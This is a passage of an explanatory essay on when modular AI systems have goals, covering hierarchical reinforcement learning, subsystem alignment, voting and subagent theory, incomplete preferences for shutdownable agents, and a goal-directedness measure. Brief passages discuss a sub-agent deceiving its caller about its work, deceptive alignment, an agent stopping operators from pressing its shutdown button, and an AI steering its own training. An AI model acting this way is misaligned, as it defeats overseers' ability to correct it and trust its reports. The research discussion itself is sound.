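| Near | 3 | 8 | 11 | −3 | −11 |
| Far | 5 | 3 | 8 | −5 | −8 |

If the pseudo-reward is 0 at both doors, the exit module learns to leave as fast as it can, so it takes the near door. This saves two steps in the first room but adds five in the second. The second module then takes the shortest path from where it starts. Each module does its subtask perfectly, so the policy is recursively optimal, but the robot takes 11 steps when it could have taken 8.

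The programmer can fix this by setting each door's pseudo-reward to the value of the remaining journey, which is −8 at the near door and −3 at the far one. The exit module's score then equals the value of the whole trip, and it chooses the far door. From this starting square, any advantage of more than 2 points for the far door would have been enough. But from a square where the far door is four steps further away than the near one, an advantage of 3 points would leave the module choosing the near door, even though the route through the far door is one step shorter overall. Only the full difference of 5 points gives the right choice from every square.

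To set these values, the programmer has to know or guess how the rest of the task will go. Dietterich mentions an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and revises them until the whole policy is hierarchically optimal. The algorithm has to solve the problem repeatedly, which is not always faster than solving it without modules. In his experiments, Dietterich usually gave the desired final states a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a fixed penalty such as −100.

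Even a hierarchically optimal policy is only the best one that the hierarchy allows. If the programmer had supplied an exit module that could use only the near door, the best possible policy would take 11 steps, and the program could never learn the 8-step route.

A small mistake in defining a subtask can do much more damage. Dietterich considers a case where the robot can also walk back into the first room, and the second module's subtask ends successfully when the robot either reaches the target *or leaves the room*. From most squares in the second room, a door is closer than the target. The second module therefore sends the robot back to the first room, the exit module sends it out again, and the cycle repeats forever, with each module succeeding every time. Someone watching might reasonably conclude that the robot's goal is to walk through doors. The code shows that the program still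 loses a point for every step and that the top-level task ends only at the target, so the program has the goal of reaching the target even though its behaviour would never reveal it.

Dietterich accepted recursive optimality, despite these problems, because it lets a module learn its subtask without regard to what called it. The taxi can learn to navigate once and use the same module for both halves of the journey. This would be harder if Navigate's goal depended on whether a passenger was waiting or already on board.

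### Subgoals that point back

With the corrected pseudo-rewards, the exit module still deals only with the first room, but its goal now reflects what the whole system needs. Demski and Garrabrant (2018) call for this in general in *Subsystem Alignment*, part of MIRI's *Embedded Agency* series. In their example, if an agent that builds houses creates a sub-agent to build stairs, the sub-agent should care about stairs only in the context of houses. Its subgoal should, in their phrase, "point back" to the main goal.

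It is hard to see how a sub-agent could aim at exactly what the larger agent needs without being given the whole goal. A stair-builder that knew and cared about everything that makes a good house would be a second house-builder, and dividing the work would have achieved nothing. If it has only part of the goal, its aims will differ from what the larger agent needs. A capable sub-agent might then find it easier to convince the larger agent that it had built good stairs than to build them.

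The size of the gap varies a lot. Two numbers were enough to close it for the exit module, because the only thing about the first room that mattered later was which door the robot used. If the robot also left mud that somebody had to clean up, the module would need a further penalty for mud. For a house, a list of such penalties might never be complete.

Rohin Shah, commenting on Demski and Garrabrant's essay, suggested that limits on subsystems could solve much of the problem. A subsystem could pursue its subgoal for a fixed time, with a restricted set of actions or only by familiar methods. When Shah writes a post, he aims to make it good and rarely thinks about how it serves his larger goals, but he doesn't polish every sentence for ever. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist added that many modules have very narrow outputs. One machine-learning model that nostalgebraist worked on could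 only choose which items from a set to show a user, and even a superhuman system could do little harm that way. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, replied that the basic problem remains whether the subsystem is clever or stupid, because it can't fully solve a problem if nobody can tell it enough about what the solution is for.

He is right about the subsystem considered alone, but the caller can sometimes supply what is missing. The chess engine's goal does not point back to the tutor's, since the engine would win every game if it chose the moves. But it only returns scores, which the tutor's code compares with zero. The exit module has already taken the robot to a door by the time it hands back control, and the next module has to start from there. A subgoal that points back is therefore much more necessary for a module that acts in the world than for one that only makes suggestions, at least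 when the caller can judge the suggestions.

### Whether the outermost loop needs a goal

The robot, the taxi and the tutor each have a goal at the top of the program because a programmer put one there. A *dispatcher*, a program that sends each request to a suitable module and prints the result, need not have one. It might send chess positions to an engine, sums to a calculator and journeys to a route planner. The engine searches for a win and the planner searches for a short route, and both may do this better than any human. But the dispatcher's own code contains only a rule for sorting requests. It never compares outcomes, whereas the tutor compares the engine's scores with a target at every turn.

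When the calculator breaks, the dispatcher prints the error message and waits for the next request. Saying that it is trying to get every request answered predicts what it does on an ordinary day, but not what it does in this case. A few more lines of code could make it check each answer, try another module if the check failed, and continue until the user accepted the result. The program would then have a success test and a loop, like the gripping routine, and it would make sense to say that its goal was to satisfy the user.

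Much writing on AI risk assumes that a sufficiently capable system will have one fixed, top-level goal. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asked why. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as general as a human's.) The post describes the assumed design as a "wrapper", an outermost loop that has one unchanging terminal goal and decides when to use each of the system's abilities. A system that wanted to make paperclips might contain a routine for winning at chess. That routine would explain why it played well, since wanting paperclips doesn't help it choose a chess move. The same is true of more general abilities, such as planning or proving theorems. If those abilities account for everything the system does well, it is not obvious what the wrapper adds. People plan across every area of life and became far more capable than other apes,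 but their goals change, and they often welcome the change.

Nostalgebraist already granted that a system with a fixed goal would try to protect it, just as someone whose only goal is to prevent violence would refuse a pill that would make them violent. But this doesn't explain how the system would come to have a fixed goal.

One answer under nostalgebraist's post tries to fill that gap by comparing an agent whose goals change over time to several agents competing for the same resources. In its example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice would like to chain the werewolf up or cure herself. Or she and the werewolf could agree on a compromise and become a single agent that pursues it, which both might prefer to endlessly undoing each other's work. An agent that could modify itself might this way end up with a fixed goal even though it began without one.

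The argument works only if each temporary goal concerns what happens after it stops controlling the system. Human Alice cares about what happens on the night of the full moon. The dispatcher's engine has no goal beyond the current position, so it has no reason to prevent the next request from going to the calculator. A system that switched between long-term goals would have much more reason to settle on one.

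Another answer is that a mind with constantly shifting goals would still pursue the subgoals that help with almost anything, such as acquiring resources. This is a good reason not to assume that a system without a wrapper is safe. But it amounts to a concession on nostalgebraist's question about structure, because the dangerous system it describes has no fixed goal.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues from training instead. It considers an agent that developers train to score well on some measure in an enormous variety of situations, many of them new to the agent. According to the essay, any collection of habits will fail in some of these situations, so the agent can score well in all of them only if it represents the measure internally and pursues it directly. A calculator can work without an explicit goal, and good habits may be enough in a fairly stable environment.

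A critic in the comments replied that this confuses how an agent makes decisions with what it aims at. An agent with a quite different fixed goal could score just as well, as in deceptive alignment. Training could also produce an agent with no wrapper. Its habits might call on a general problem-solver in unfamiliar situations, store the new habit it produced, and then carry on as before. The problem-solver would be a module that the habits used, and it would not control them. The essayist still expected training to push whatever generated new habits towards the measure, but made the substantial concession that it might not be a fixed wrapper. The need to cope with new situations is a good argument for a general problem-solver, but it doesn't show that a permanent goal has to control it.

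A later reviewer of nostalgebraist's post doubted that there was any strong pull towards a fixed outer goal, noting that the same reasoning would seem to imply that humans are automatically strategic, which they are not. The reviewer expected the data and the goals that people deliberately specify to matter far more.

The outermost loop can also have a goal that is hard to classify as fixed or changing. One commenter described designs, suggested by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, in which a program assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions and updates them as it learns what people want. The program might assign a probability of about 95% to fetching coffee being mildly good and still not fetch it, because of a 5% chance that it is so wrong about what people want that the result would be catastrophic. A reader of the code could say that the program's goal changes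 with the evidence, or that its goal has always been to do what people want. The code supports both descriptions, and they predict the same actions.

*Context-dependent consequentialism* is an unfinished dialogue that began with a claim by Jeremy Gillen that very capable AI will be goal-directed. It distinguishes systems that work towards one fixed goal in every context from systems that can work towards goals but take them from the context. The dispatcher and its modules together fit the second description, because the modules take their goals from the context when a request arrives. Gillen claims that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and that context-dependent goals are unstable once a system reflects on them. The second claim does not apply to the dispatcher, because its code has no routine for reflection, but it may well apply to a system that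 can examine and rewrite its own goals. The dispatcher shows only that a system can have powerful modules without having a top-level goal.

### Programs without labelled modules

In each of these programs, a person divided the work into modules and wrote down what each one was for. Dietterich required the programmer to supply the hierarchy, and his algorithm learned only how each module should do its job. Some of the evidence can still disappear, because the algorithm uses pseudo-rewards only during learning. Someone given only the finished policy for the two-door robot, as a list of which way to step from each square, could see that it headed for the far door, but would not see the −8 and −3 that taught it to do so.

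A reader can learn much less from the design of a neural network. Its developers write a training program, which adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network performs well. The resulting network has no variable labelled "Goal" and no line where one named routine calls another. MIRI points out that writing a program that finds a good translation system is easier than writing the translation system directly, but the resulting system is often difficult to analyse.

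Watching a program run is a poor substitute for examining its design. MIRI gives the example of a program that must print only the digit 1, where a single 0 would be a disaster. A person can usually check this by reading the program if it is short and clearly written, but someone who can only watch the output has to decide how many 1s are enough. Of all the programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so, and an observer would have to watch for at least that long to be certain. As programs get longer, this time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

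A developer could put the chess tutor in the same position by replacing its levelling rule with a neural network trained on thousands of lessons. The engine would still be a labelled module, and the code would still show that its scores went into the network and a move came out. But the choice of move would depend on weights that no programmer had set. A reader looking for the stored target of zero would not know which weights to change, or whether the network had a target at all.

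## When goals of parts add up to a goal of the whole

Someone who can't understand a system's code may still know what each part prefers and how the system combines those preferences, and sometimes that is enough to work out whether the whole can have a goal. A programmer using Dietterich's method can adjust a module's pseudo-reward until the module serves the larger task. Suppose instead that the parts' preferences are fixed and only the rule for combining them can change.

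### Majority voting

Suppose the chess tutor contains three modules that vote on whether the day's lesson will be an endgame drill (A), a set of puzzles (B) or a quick game (C). The first module ranks the options by how much the child would learn, the second by how much the child would enjoy them, and the third by how little preparation they need.

| Module | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
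| Learning | A | B | C |
| Enjoyment | B | C | A |
| Preparation | C | A | B |

Each ranking is consistent, but combining them by majority vote produces a cycle. Learning and preparation rank A above B, learning and enjoyment rank B above C, and enjoyment and preparation rank C above A. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. No utility function can represent one, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

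A child who disliked lessons could exploit this. Suppose the tutor has planned the drill for a 30-minute lesson, each change of plan uses up a minute, and every module ranks getting its preferred activity above saving a minute. The child suggests a quick game, then the puzzles, then the drill, and each suggestion wins by two votes to one. The tutor is back to the drill with 27 minutes left, and the child can start again. Economists and philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*, and researchers who test the consistency of language models look for the same kind of cycle.

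The developer could stop the cycle by holding only two votes, the first between two of the lessons and the second between the winner and the remaining lesson. But then the order of voting decides the result, because the lesson left out of the first vote always wins. If the modules compared the drill with the puzzles first every day for a year, the tutor might seem devoted to quick games, even though the voting order had produced that choice.

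With some other preferences, majority voting gives the whole a consistent aim. Suppose the modules vote on the length of the lesson, with ideal lengths of 20, 30 and 45 minutes, and each module likes a lesson less the further it is from that module's ideal in either direction. A 30-minute lesson then wins every vote, because two modules prefer it to anything shorter and two prefer it to anything longer. The whole therefore has the same aim as the middle module. The economist Duncan Black published the general result in 1948.

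### Voting on reasons

Majority votes on judgements can also contradict each other. Suppose all three modules agree that the tutor should enter the child for a tournament if and only if the child is strong enough and enjoys competition.

| | Strong enough? | Enjoys competition? | Enter the child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Module 3 | No | Yes | No |
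| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This pattern is called the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, on connected questions like these, no voting procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of members' views, gives all members an equal say and treats every question alike.

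One solution is to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. The tutor would then enter the child, although two of its three modules think it should not. With a third condition, such as the child having a free weekend, the tutor could enter the child even though all three modules think it should not. This happens if each module rejects a different condition, because every condition then passes by two votes to one.

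List and Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), use the dilemma to argue that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' attitudes, and that a suitably organised group can be an agent in its own right. In their view, the group's attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they are organised, but nobody could learn the group's view of the tournament just by asking each member about it.

This is a good reason not to assume that the whole shares the most common goal among its parts. It doesn't show that the tutor has a goal, though, since a single decision about a tournament fits many goals. Evidence of a goal would have to come from a long run of decisions that made sense together.

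### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under three assumptions, there is only one form a whole's goal can take:

- Each part maximises expected utility, which means that it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results.
- The whole also maximises expected utility, using the same probabilities.
- The whole respects unanimity. If every part is indifferent between two gambles, so is the whole.

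The whole's utility must then be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the whole also shares every preference on which the parts agree, none of the weights needs to be negative.

A pair of gambles shows why the parts' utilities have to add up. Suppose two modules can each get a utility of 0 or 1. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides which module gets 1 while the other gets 0. In the second, it decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Each module's expected utility is one half in either gamble, so both modules are indifferent. Harsanyi assumes that the whole is indifferent whenever all its parts are, so it must be indifferent here too. If the whole's utility is 0 when both modules get 0, its utility when both get 1 must therefore equal the sum of its utilities when only one of them does. A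 whole that preferred its modules to do equally well would choose the second gamble, which would violate Harsanyi's assumption.

The theorem assumes that the whole maximises expected utility, so it does not prove that the whole has a goal. It also does not set the weights, because doubling all of a module's utilities leaves that module's choices unchanged but halves the weight it needs.

The original chess tutor violates the unanimity assumption. If its engine values a draw halfway between a win and a loss, the engine is indifferent between a certain draw and equal chances of winning and losing. A tutor that wants level games prefers the draw. Because the tutor's preferences can depart from the engine's in this way, the theorem does not link their goals.

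### When the weights change

Suppose the tutor does follow a weighted sum, but the weights change. Tomorrow's lesson can be a drill, worth 1 to the learning module and 0 to the enjoyment module, or a game, worth 0 to learning and 1 to enjoyment. In the morning, learning has a weight of 0.7 and enjoyment 0.3, so the tutor gives up a minute of the lesson to change the plan from a game to a drill. By evening the weights have swapped, and the tutor gives up another minute to change the plan back.

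At each moment the tutor fits Harsanyi's theorem, but over the day it has given up two minutes to end up with the plan it had at breakfast. No fixed utility function explains this. One could if the tutor were choosing what to do at that moment instead of choosing a plan, because it might value drills in the morning and games in the evening, and give up the two minutes to have both. Like Alice and her werewolf, the morning and evening tutors might do better to agree on a compromise.

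Something similar happens in financial markets, where traders' influence rises and falls with their wealth. Two histories can end in the same prices but leave different traders rich, and the market as a whole will then hold different assets. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a market therefore has no utility function in general, or, in economists' terms, no "representative agent", even though markets are the standard example of a system that nobody can exploit.

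### Committees with vetoes

Wentworth argues that a market resembles a committee whose members can each veto a change. In his example, two people share a pizza. One likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and each approves any change that doesn't leave them worse off. They will agree to replace plain cheese with either topping, or to replace one topping with both. But they won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni.

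Such a committee has *incomplete preferences*, because it ranks neither topping above the other. An indifferent committee would swap toppings for a small reward, but this one keeps what it has. Its preferences also depend on which offers it has already accepted. If it has plain cheese and someone offers it mushroom, it accepts and will then refuse pepperoni. It would have kept the pepperoni if that offer had come first.

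Nobody can lead this committee through a series of changes that returns it to the same pizza with less money (a "money pump"), because every change it accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before.

Wentworth also argues the converse, that with a finite number of options, a veto committee with enough members can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. He handles path dependence by treating "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" as different states, even though they look the same from outside. He leaves choices under uncertainty as an open problem.

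He takes this as theoretical support for the idea that a human mind consists of negotiating subagents. That goes too far on this evidence alone. The result shows that a committee could produce the behaviour, but so could a single program that keeps what it has unless the alternative is better in every respect.

### A contract to give up the vetoes

Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the committee would change. Nate Soares of MIRI had persuaded Wentworth that the committee was missing out on gains. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Wentworth's character argues that competition weeds out systems that others can drain of resources, but gives systems no similar reason to avoid path dependence. His opponent replies that they do have a reason, because path dependence makes them pass up gains.

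In the new example, David and John choose between three toppings. David gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3, while John gives anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Both could gain if each agreed to give up his veto provided the other did too.

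Whether such a contract benefits both depends on which offers arrive. Suppose they get one offer on each of 80 evenings. On 20 evenings they have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and on the other 60 they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
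| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| John gives up his veto; David has a one-in-three chance of losing his | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

If both give up their vetoes, David loses out. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for the two to make a random draw when they sign, and the last row gives averages over that draw. The expected number of anchovy pizzas is the same as before the contract, but 20 mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni, which both members prefer.

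They argue that such gains are available whenever a system prefers one option to another but doesn't rank a third option against either. A system that took every such gain would end up with preferences that a utility function can represent. So parts with separate goals would have an incentive to become a whole with one goal, although luck and bargaining would help determine which goal.

Wentworth and Lorell did not claim a rigorous proof, and they listed several weaknesses. Their traders ignore the future when accepting or refusing a pizza but think carefully about it when signing the contract, which could make sense if a designer, or training, sets the preferences in advance. If David and John disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find odds that suit them both, though bets or insurance might help. Bargaining can also break down. And if people can trade a worse pizza for a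 better one later, the value of each pizza will change over time, so the contract would have to cover a whole strategy.

### Keeping gaps without losing out

The dispute matters in practice because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* suggests giving an agent preferences only between courses of events of the same length. The agent could then work hard at a task without preferring either an early or a late shutdown. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable system might remove the gap in its preferences that makes it safe.

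Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argued that an agent can avoid accepting a sure loss or missing a sure gain without ranking every pair of options. The proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent looks ahead, rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. If it later has several acceptable ways to continue, it avoids any that are worse than something it could have had earlier.

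Suppose a system ranks the toppings as David and John's committee does. It has mushroom and knows that it can switch to anchovy and then to pepperoni. The veto committee would refuse the anchovy and stay with mushroom. Petersen's rule excludes ending up with mushroom, because pepperoni is available and better, but allows either anchovy or pepperoni. If the system had instead traded pepperoni for anchovy, the rule would stop it from then accepting mushroom. In both cases, the rule keeps the system from ending up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, without requiring it to rank anchovy against pepperoni.

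Petersen proved results of this kind for agents that reconsider their plans at every step and for agents that predict their own later choices. For agents that stick to their original plan, the results follow almost immediately. These results refute the claim that incomplete preferences *must* lead to bad strategies, but they don't show that two members with vetoes would adopt his rule. John would be giving up a mushroom pizza worth 2 to him for a gamble between pepperoni, worth 3, and anchovy, worth 1, so he should agree only if the chance of pepperoni is at least one half.

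Petersen also examined whether an agent that follows his rule would gradually fill in its missing preferences. He argues that it does not when it knows which choices lie ahead. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick one arbitrarily and walk towards it. An observer can then predict where the mule will go, but the mule has not come to prefer what it picked. If unexpected options appear later, the agent may sometimes have to choose one option over another even though it can't compare them. Petersen proved a limit to this for cases without chance events in which the agent can compare options within groups but not between them. The best options in the different groups remain open to arbitrary choice, however many decisions the agent faces. For example, if the only toppings are mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, the agent can always pick either pepperoni or anchovy.

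Wentworth objected that once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so Petersen had only moved the problem to the choice of plan. An agent with no preference about its shutdown button might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses it, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen answered that the options an agent would have accepted at the outset show where its preferences have gaps.

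They are partly answering different questions. Someone who restarts the agent many times will see it make different choices and will find no fixed goal. But once the agent has chosen, a goal predicts its behavior very well, and that matters more for shutdown.

### Kulveit's hierarchical agency

In all these examples, someone specifies the parts and the rule, then asks whether the result behaves like an agent. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with Anthropic's language model Claude, Jan Kulveit calls for a general mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, which would do for them what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. He counts a collective as an agent if Dennett's intentional stance is useful for predicting it, and he is interested in cases, such as companies and states, where this is true of both the collective and its members.

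Kulveit sets three requirements:

- The theory should describe agents at every level with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent.
- It should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and collectives that gain power at their members' expense.
- Its objects should represent something like goals and beliefs.

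He thinks active inference, a theory that describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs, comes close in some respects. He would eventually like to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Such a definition would be useful, for example, for an AI system whose training has given it separate tendencies towards helpfulness and harmlessness, and which can influence its own later training.

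A reader objected that neuroscientists find little use for treating a human mind as several agents, and expected the components of early AGI systems not to be very agent-like either. The reader also asked if the important question was simply whether the agent at the top had acceptable goals. Kulveit replied that the higher level need not be the more powerful one, and gave the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which is a collective agent of a sort but much weaker than its members. Another reader warned that in physics the laws that describe small parts often stop applying at larger scales, so a single theory might not work for every level.

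The theory does not yet exist, so the objections are about whether it is worth looking for. The chess tutor example gives the sceptics some support. A utility function can describe both the engine and the tutor, which meets Kulveit's first requirement, but it adds little to the tutor's one-line rule.

### Ngo's coalitional agency

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Coalitional agency* (2024), starts from how an agent's goals might change as it learns. A medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven may later conclude that souls and heaven do not exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding suffering while alive. Ngo expects advanced agents to balance a wish to preserve their old goals against a wish to make their goals simpler and more systematic. He makes three assumptions about how this works:

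- An agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests.
- These subagents bargain with a higher-level goal of making the agent's goals more systematic, and the bargaining shapes how the goals develop.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they do affect the subagents' bargaining positions and their ability to make binding agreements.

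If he is right, an AI's goals would depend heavily on its early history and need not reduce to pursuing one simple thing. Ngo also doubts that such a coalition should satisfy all the axioms of expected utility. One of them, independence, implies that an agent indifferent between two outcomes should also be indifferent between either outcome and a coin toss over the two. A coalition might reasonably prefer the coin toss because it gives each member a fair chance. Harsanyi's theorem would not apply to such a coalition, so its goal need not be a weighted sum.

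Ngo himself raises objections to each assumption. The idea that whole AI systems understand their situation is speculative, and the idea that their parts do is even more so. Developers, rather than the AI's goals, usually control how training changes a neural network, although an AI might gain influence by choosing its own training data or persuading people. Nothing obviously forces a later, cleverer version of an agent to keep promises made by an earlier version. Ngo hopes that agents would keep them because they want their own later versions to do the same. He also worries that letting many subagents contribute to every decision could make an agent as dysfunctional as an ageing organisation. A reader complained that the proposal lacked a definition of a goal and details of how to model one.

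According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Ngo has suggested that a part should count as a subagent only if it responds strategically to its place in the wider world, which a chess engine does not do. By that standard, the tutor is not a coalition, and Ngo's theory would apply to it only if its modules were much more sophisticated.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Lee, Kondor and Ngo give one mathematical definition of when a group benefits its members. They describe each agent, whether part or whole, by the probabilities it assigns to possible outcomes, and treat those probabilities as a measure of what it favours. An agent's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. A member benefits from joining a group if its expected score is higher under the group's probabilities than under its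 own.

Suppose two modules both give a draw a probability of 90%. One gives 8% to a win and 2% to a loss, and the other gives 2% and 8%. Each has an expected score of about −0.375 by itself. Averaging their probabilities gives 90%, 5% and 5%, which lowers both scores to about −0.417. For two equally weighted modules, Lee and colleagues' preferred rule multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This gives about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%, and raises both scores to about −0.360. Both scores rise because the rule moves probability away from the outcomes the modules disagree about and towards the one they both favour.

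Lee and colleagues proved that averaging can never benefit some members without harming others. Multiplication can, but only when there are at least three possible outcomes, and some sets of agents are incompatible whatever weights they have. They also showed that their rule can split any agent into as many different subagents as one likes. A decomposition on paper is therefore little evidence of what is inside a system, and they do not claim that the subagents must correspond to identifiable parts of a network. Treating probability as preference is also a large assumption, because a module can predict a 90% chance of defeat without preferring defeat.

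### The same parts under different rules

The three modules that chose between the drill, the puzzles and the quick game can be combined in several ways. In each case, the tutor starts with the drill (A). The child suggests the quick game (C), then the puzzles (B), then the drill again. Every change takes a minute.

| Rule | What the tutor does | Its preferences as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accepts every change and returns to A with 27 minutes left | A cycle |
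| The enjoyment module decides | Changes to C, then to B, and stays there with 28 minutes left | B, then C, then A |
| Any module can veto a change | Stays with A | Keeps whatever it has |
| Two points for a module's favourite, one for its second choice | Stays with A | Indifferent, because every lesson has three points |

The last two rules give the same result in this test. Offering an extra minute for switching to the quick game would distinguish them. If the system adds up points, the extra minute would break the tie and it would switch, but if the learning module has a veto, it would still block the switch.

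The goals of the parts therefore neither guarantee a goal for the whole nor rule one out. The modules have the same preferences in every row, so whether the tutor has a favourite lesson depends on the rule.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, measured this effect in a simulation. They treat a group as a collective agent to the extent that modelling it as one rational agent predicts its behaviour, including its response to changes. The simulation had 1,000 citizens in five countries, and each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens gained from their own country's pollution up to a point but suffered from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as a single agent with a utility function of the same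 form as a citizen's. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicted no change.

| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule picks the level with the highest total utility for the citizens and charges them so that each does best by reporting their preferences truthfully. The country's utility is then the sum of its citizens' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, so the good result is unsurprising. The success of median voting is more informative because a utility function of the chosen form was not guaranteed to fit.

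Under the random dictator rule, one citizen chosen at random sets the level. Each choice perfectly serves that citizen's goal, but predictions that treat the country as an agent are less accurate than predictions that assume nothing has changed. Some of that error may have arisen because it was hard to learn a model from such noisy results. Jørgensen and colleagues chose simple assumptions over realistic ones and offer the simulation only as a proof of concept. They also knew every citizen's preferences and each country's voting rule, whereas an outsider watching an AI system usually would not know the equivalent facts about its modules.

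## Inferring the goal from behaviour

Someone without access to a system's code or its modules' preferences can still record what the system does. Barak and Edelman's definition needs only such a record, but they gave no way to compare rival explanations. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison numerical. It builds on Dennett's intentional stance and measures how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour.

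### Scoring a candidate goal

Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), takes three steps:

1. The observer picks out a decision that the system makes and writes down a utility function for a goal it might have.
2. For every level of success at that goal, the observer works out the most random policy that reaches it. (*Entropy* is a measure of randomness.)
3. The observer finds which of these policies best predicts the system's choices, and calculates how much better it does than guessing.

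The second step allows for mistakes by comparing the chess tutor with a range of policies, from one that always misses the goal, through one that chooses at random, to one that always achieves it. If the observer compared the tutor only with a policy that always keeps the game level, a single mistake would refute the idea that its goal is a level game.

By taking the most random policy at each level of skill, the observer assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its skill. For example, a policy could play the levelling move 80% of the time overall by always playing it when behind and playing it 60% of the time when ahead. But the goal of a level game doesn't explain that difference. The most random policy with the same success rate plays the move 80% of the time in both cases.

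In the third step, a prediction earns the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the system actually made. A prediction that was certain and right earns ln 1 = 0, and one that gave the move a 50% chance earns ln 0.5 = −0.69. In plain notation:

MEG = the highest average, over all policies m in the set, of [ln m(move) − ln(1/n)]

Here m(move) is the probability that policy m gave to the system's actual move, n is the number of moves available, and the average covers the moves the system makes. If the system makes several decisions in a row, the observer adds up the differences.

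For a single decision, each policy in the set has this form:

m(move) = e^(β × utility of the move) ÷ the sum of e^(β × utility) over all available moves

The number β measures how skilfully the policy pursues the goal. The policy picks moves at random when β is zero, approaches perfect play as β grows, and avoids the goal when β is negative. If there are two moves with utilities of 1 and 0, the policy plays the better one with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + 1), so a β of ln 4 gives 80%.

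### Scores for the tutor and the engine

The tutor is behind in half of its positions and ahead in the other half, and in both cases it plays the levelling move 80% of the time. In the calculations below, each move is a separate decision, and the move that the candidate goal favours has a utility of 1 while the other has a utility of 0. For the engine, the calculations use the moves it would play if it followed its own recommendations in the same mix of positions.

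| System | Candidate goal | How often it plays the favoured move | Average for the best prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Winning | 50% | 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69 | −0.69 + 0.69 = 0 |
| Tutor | Levelling | 80% | 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 | −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 |
| Engine | Winning | 100% | 1 × ln 1 = 0 | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 |
| Engine | Levelling | 50% | 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69 | −0.69 + 0.69 = 0 |

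In each row, the policy whose success rate matches the system's own predicts best. An observer who expected the tutor to try to win and to succeed 80% of the time would get an average of 0.5 × ln 0.8 + 0.5 × ln 0.2 = −0.92, which is worse than guessing. The coin toss is therefore the best policy in the set for predicting whether the tutor wins, and the tutor's score for winning is zero. That score doesn't reflect the engine's goal, even though the tutor consults the engine at every turn.

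MacDermott and colleagues get the same two figures in an example where a mouse can go left or right to find cheese. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always heads for it scores 0.69.

A score of 0.19 is the evidence from only one move, and over 100 moves it adds up to about 19. A record with 80 levelling moves out of 100 is roughly 235 million times as likely under the 80% policy as under a coin toss. The highest possible score for one decision among n moves is ln n, which is 0.69 for two moves and 3.4 for thirty, so scores from tasks with different numbers of options are hard to compare.

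The measure compares a goal only with guessing, not with other explanations such as a fixed rule. It gives a score of 0.19 towards levelling both to the tutor that stores a target of zero and to the tutor that has only an instruction to play the engine's second choice when ahead.

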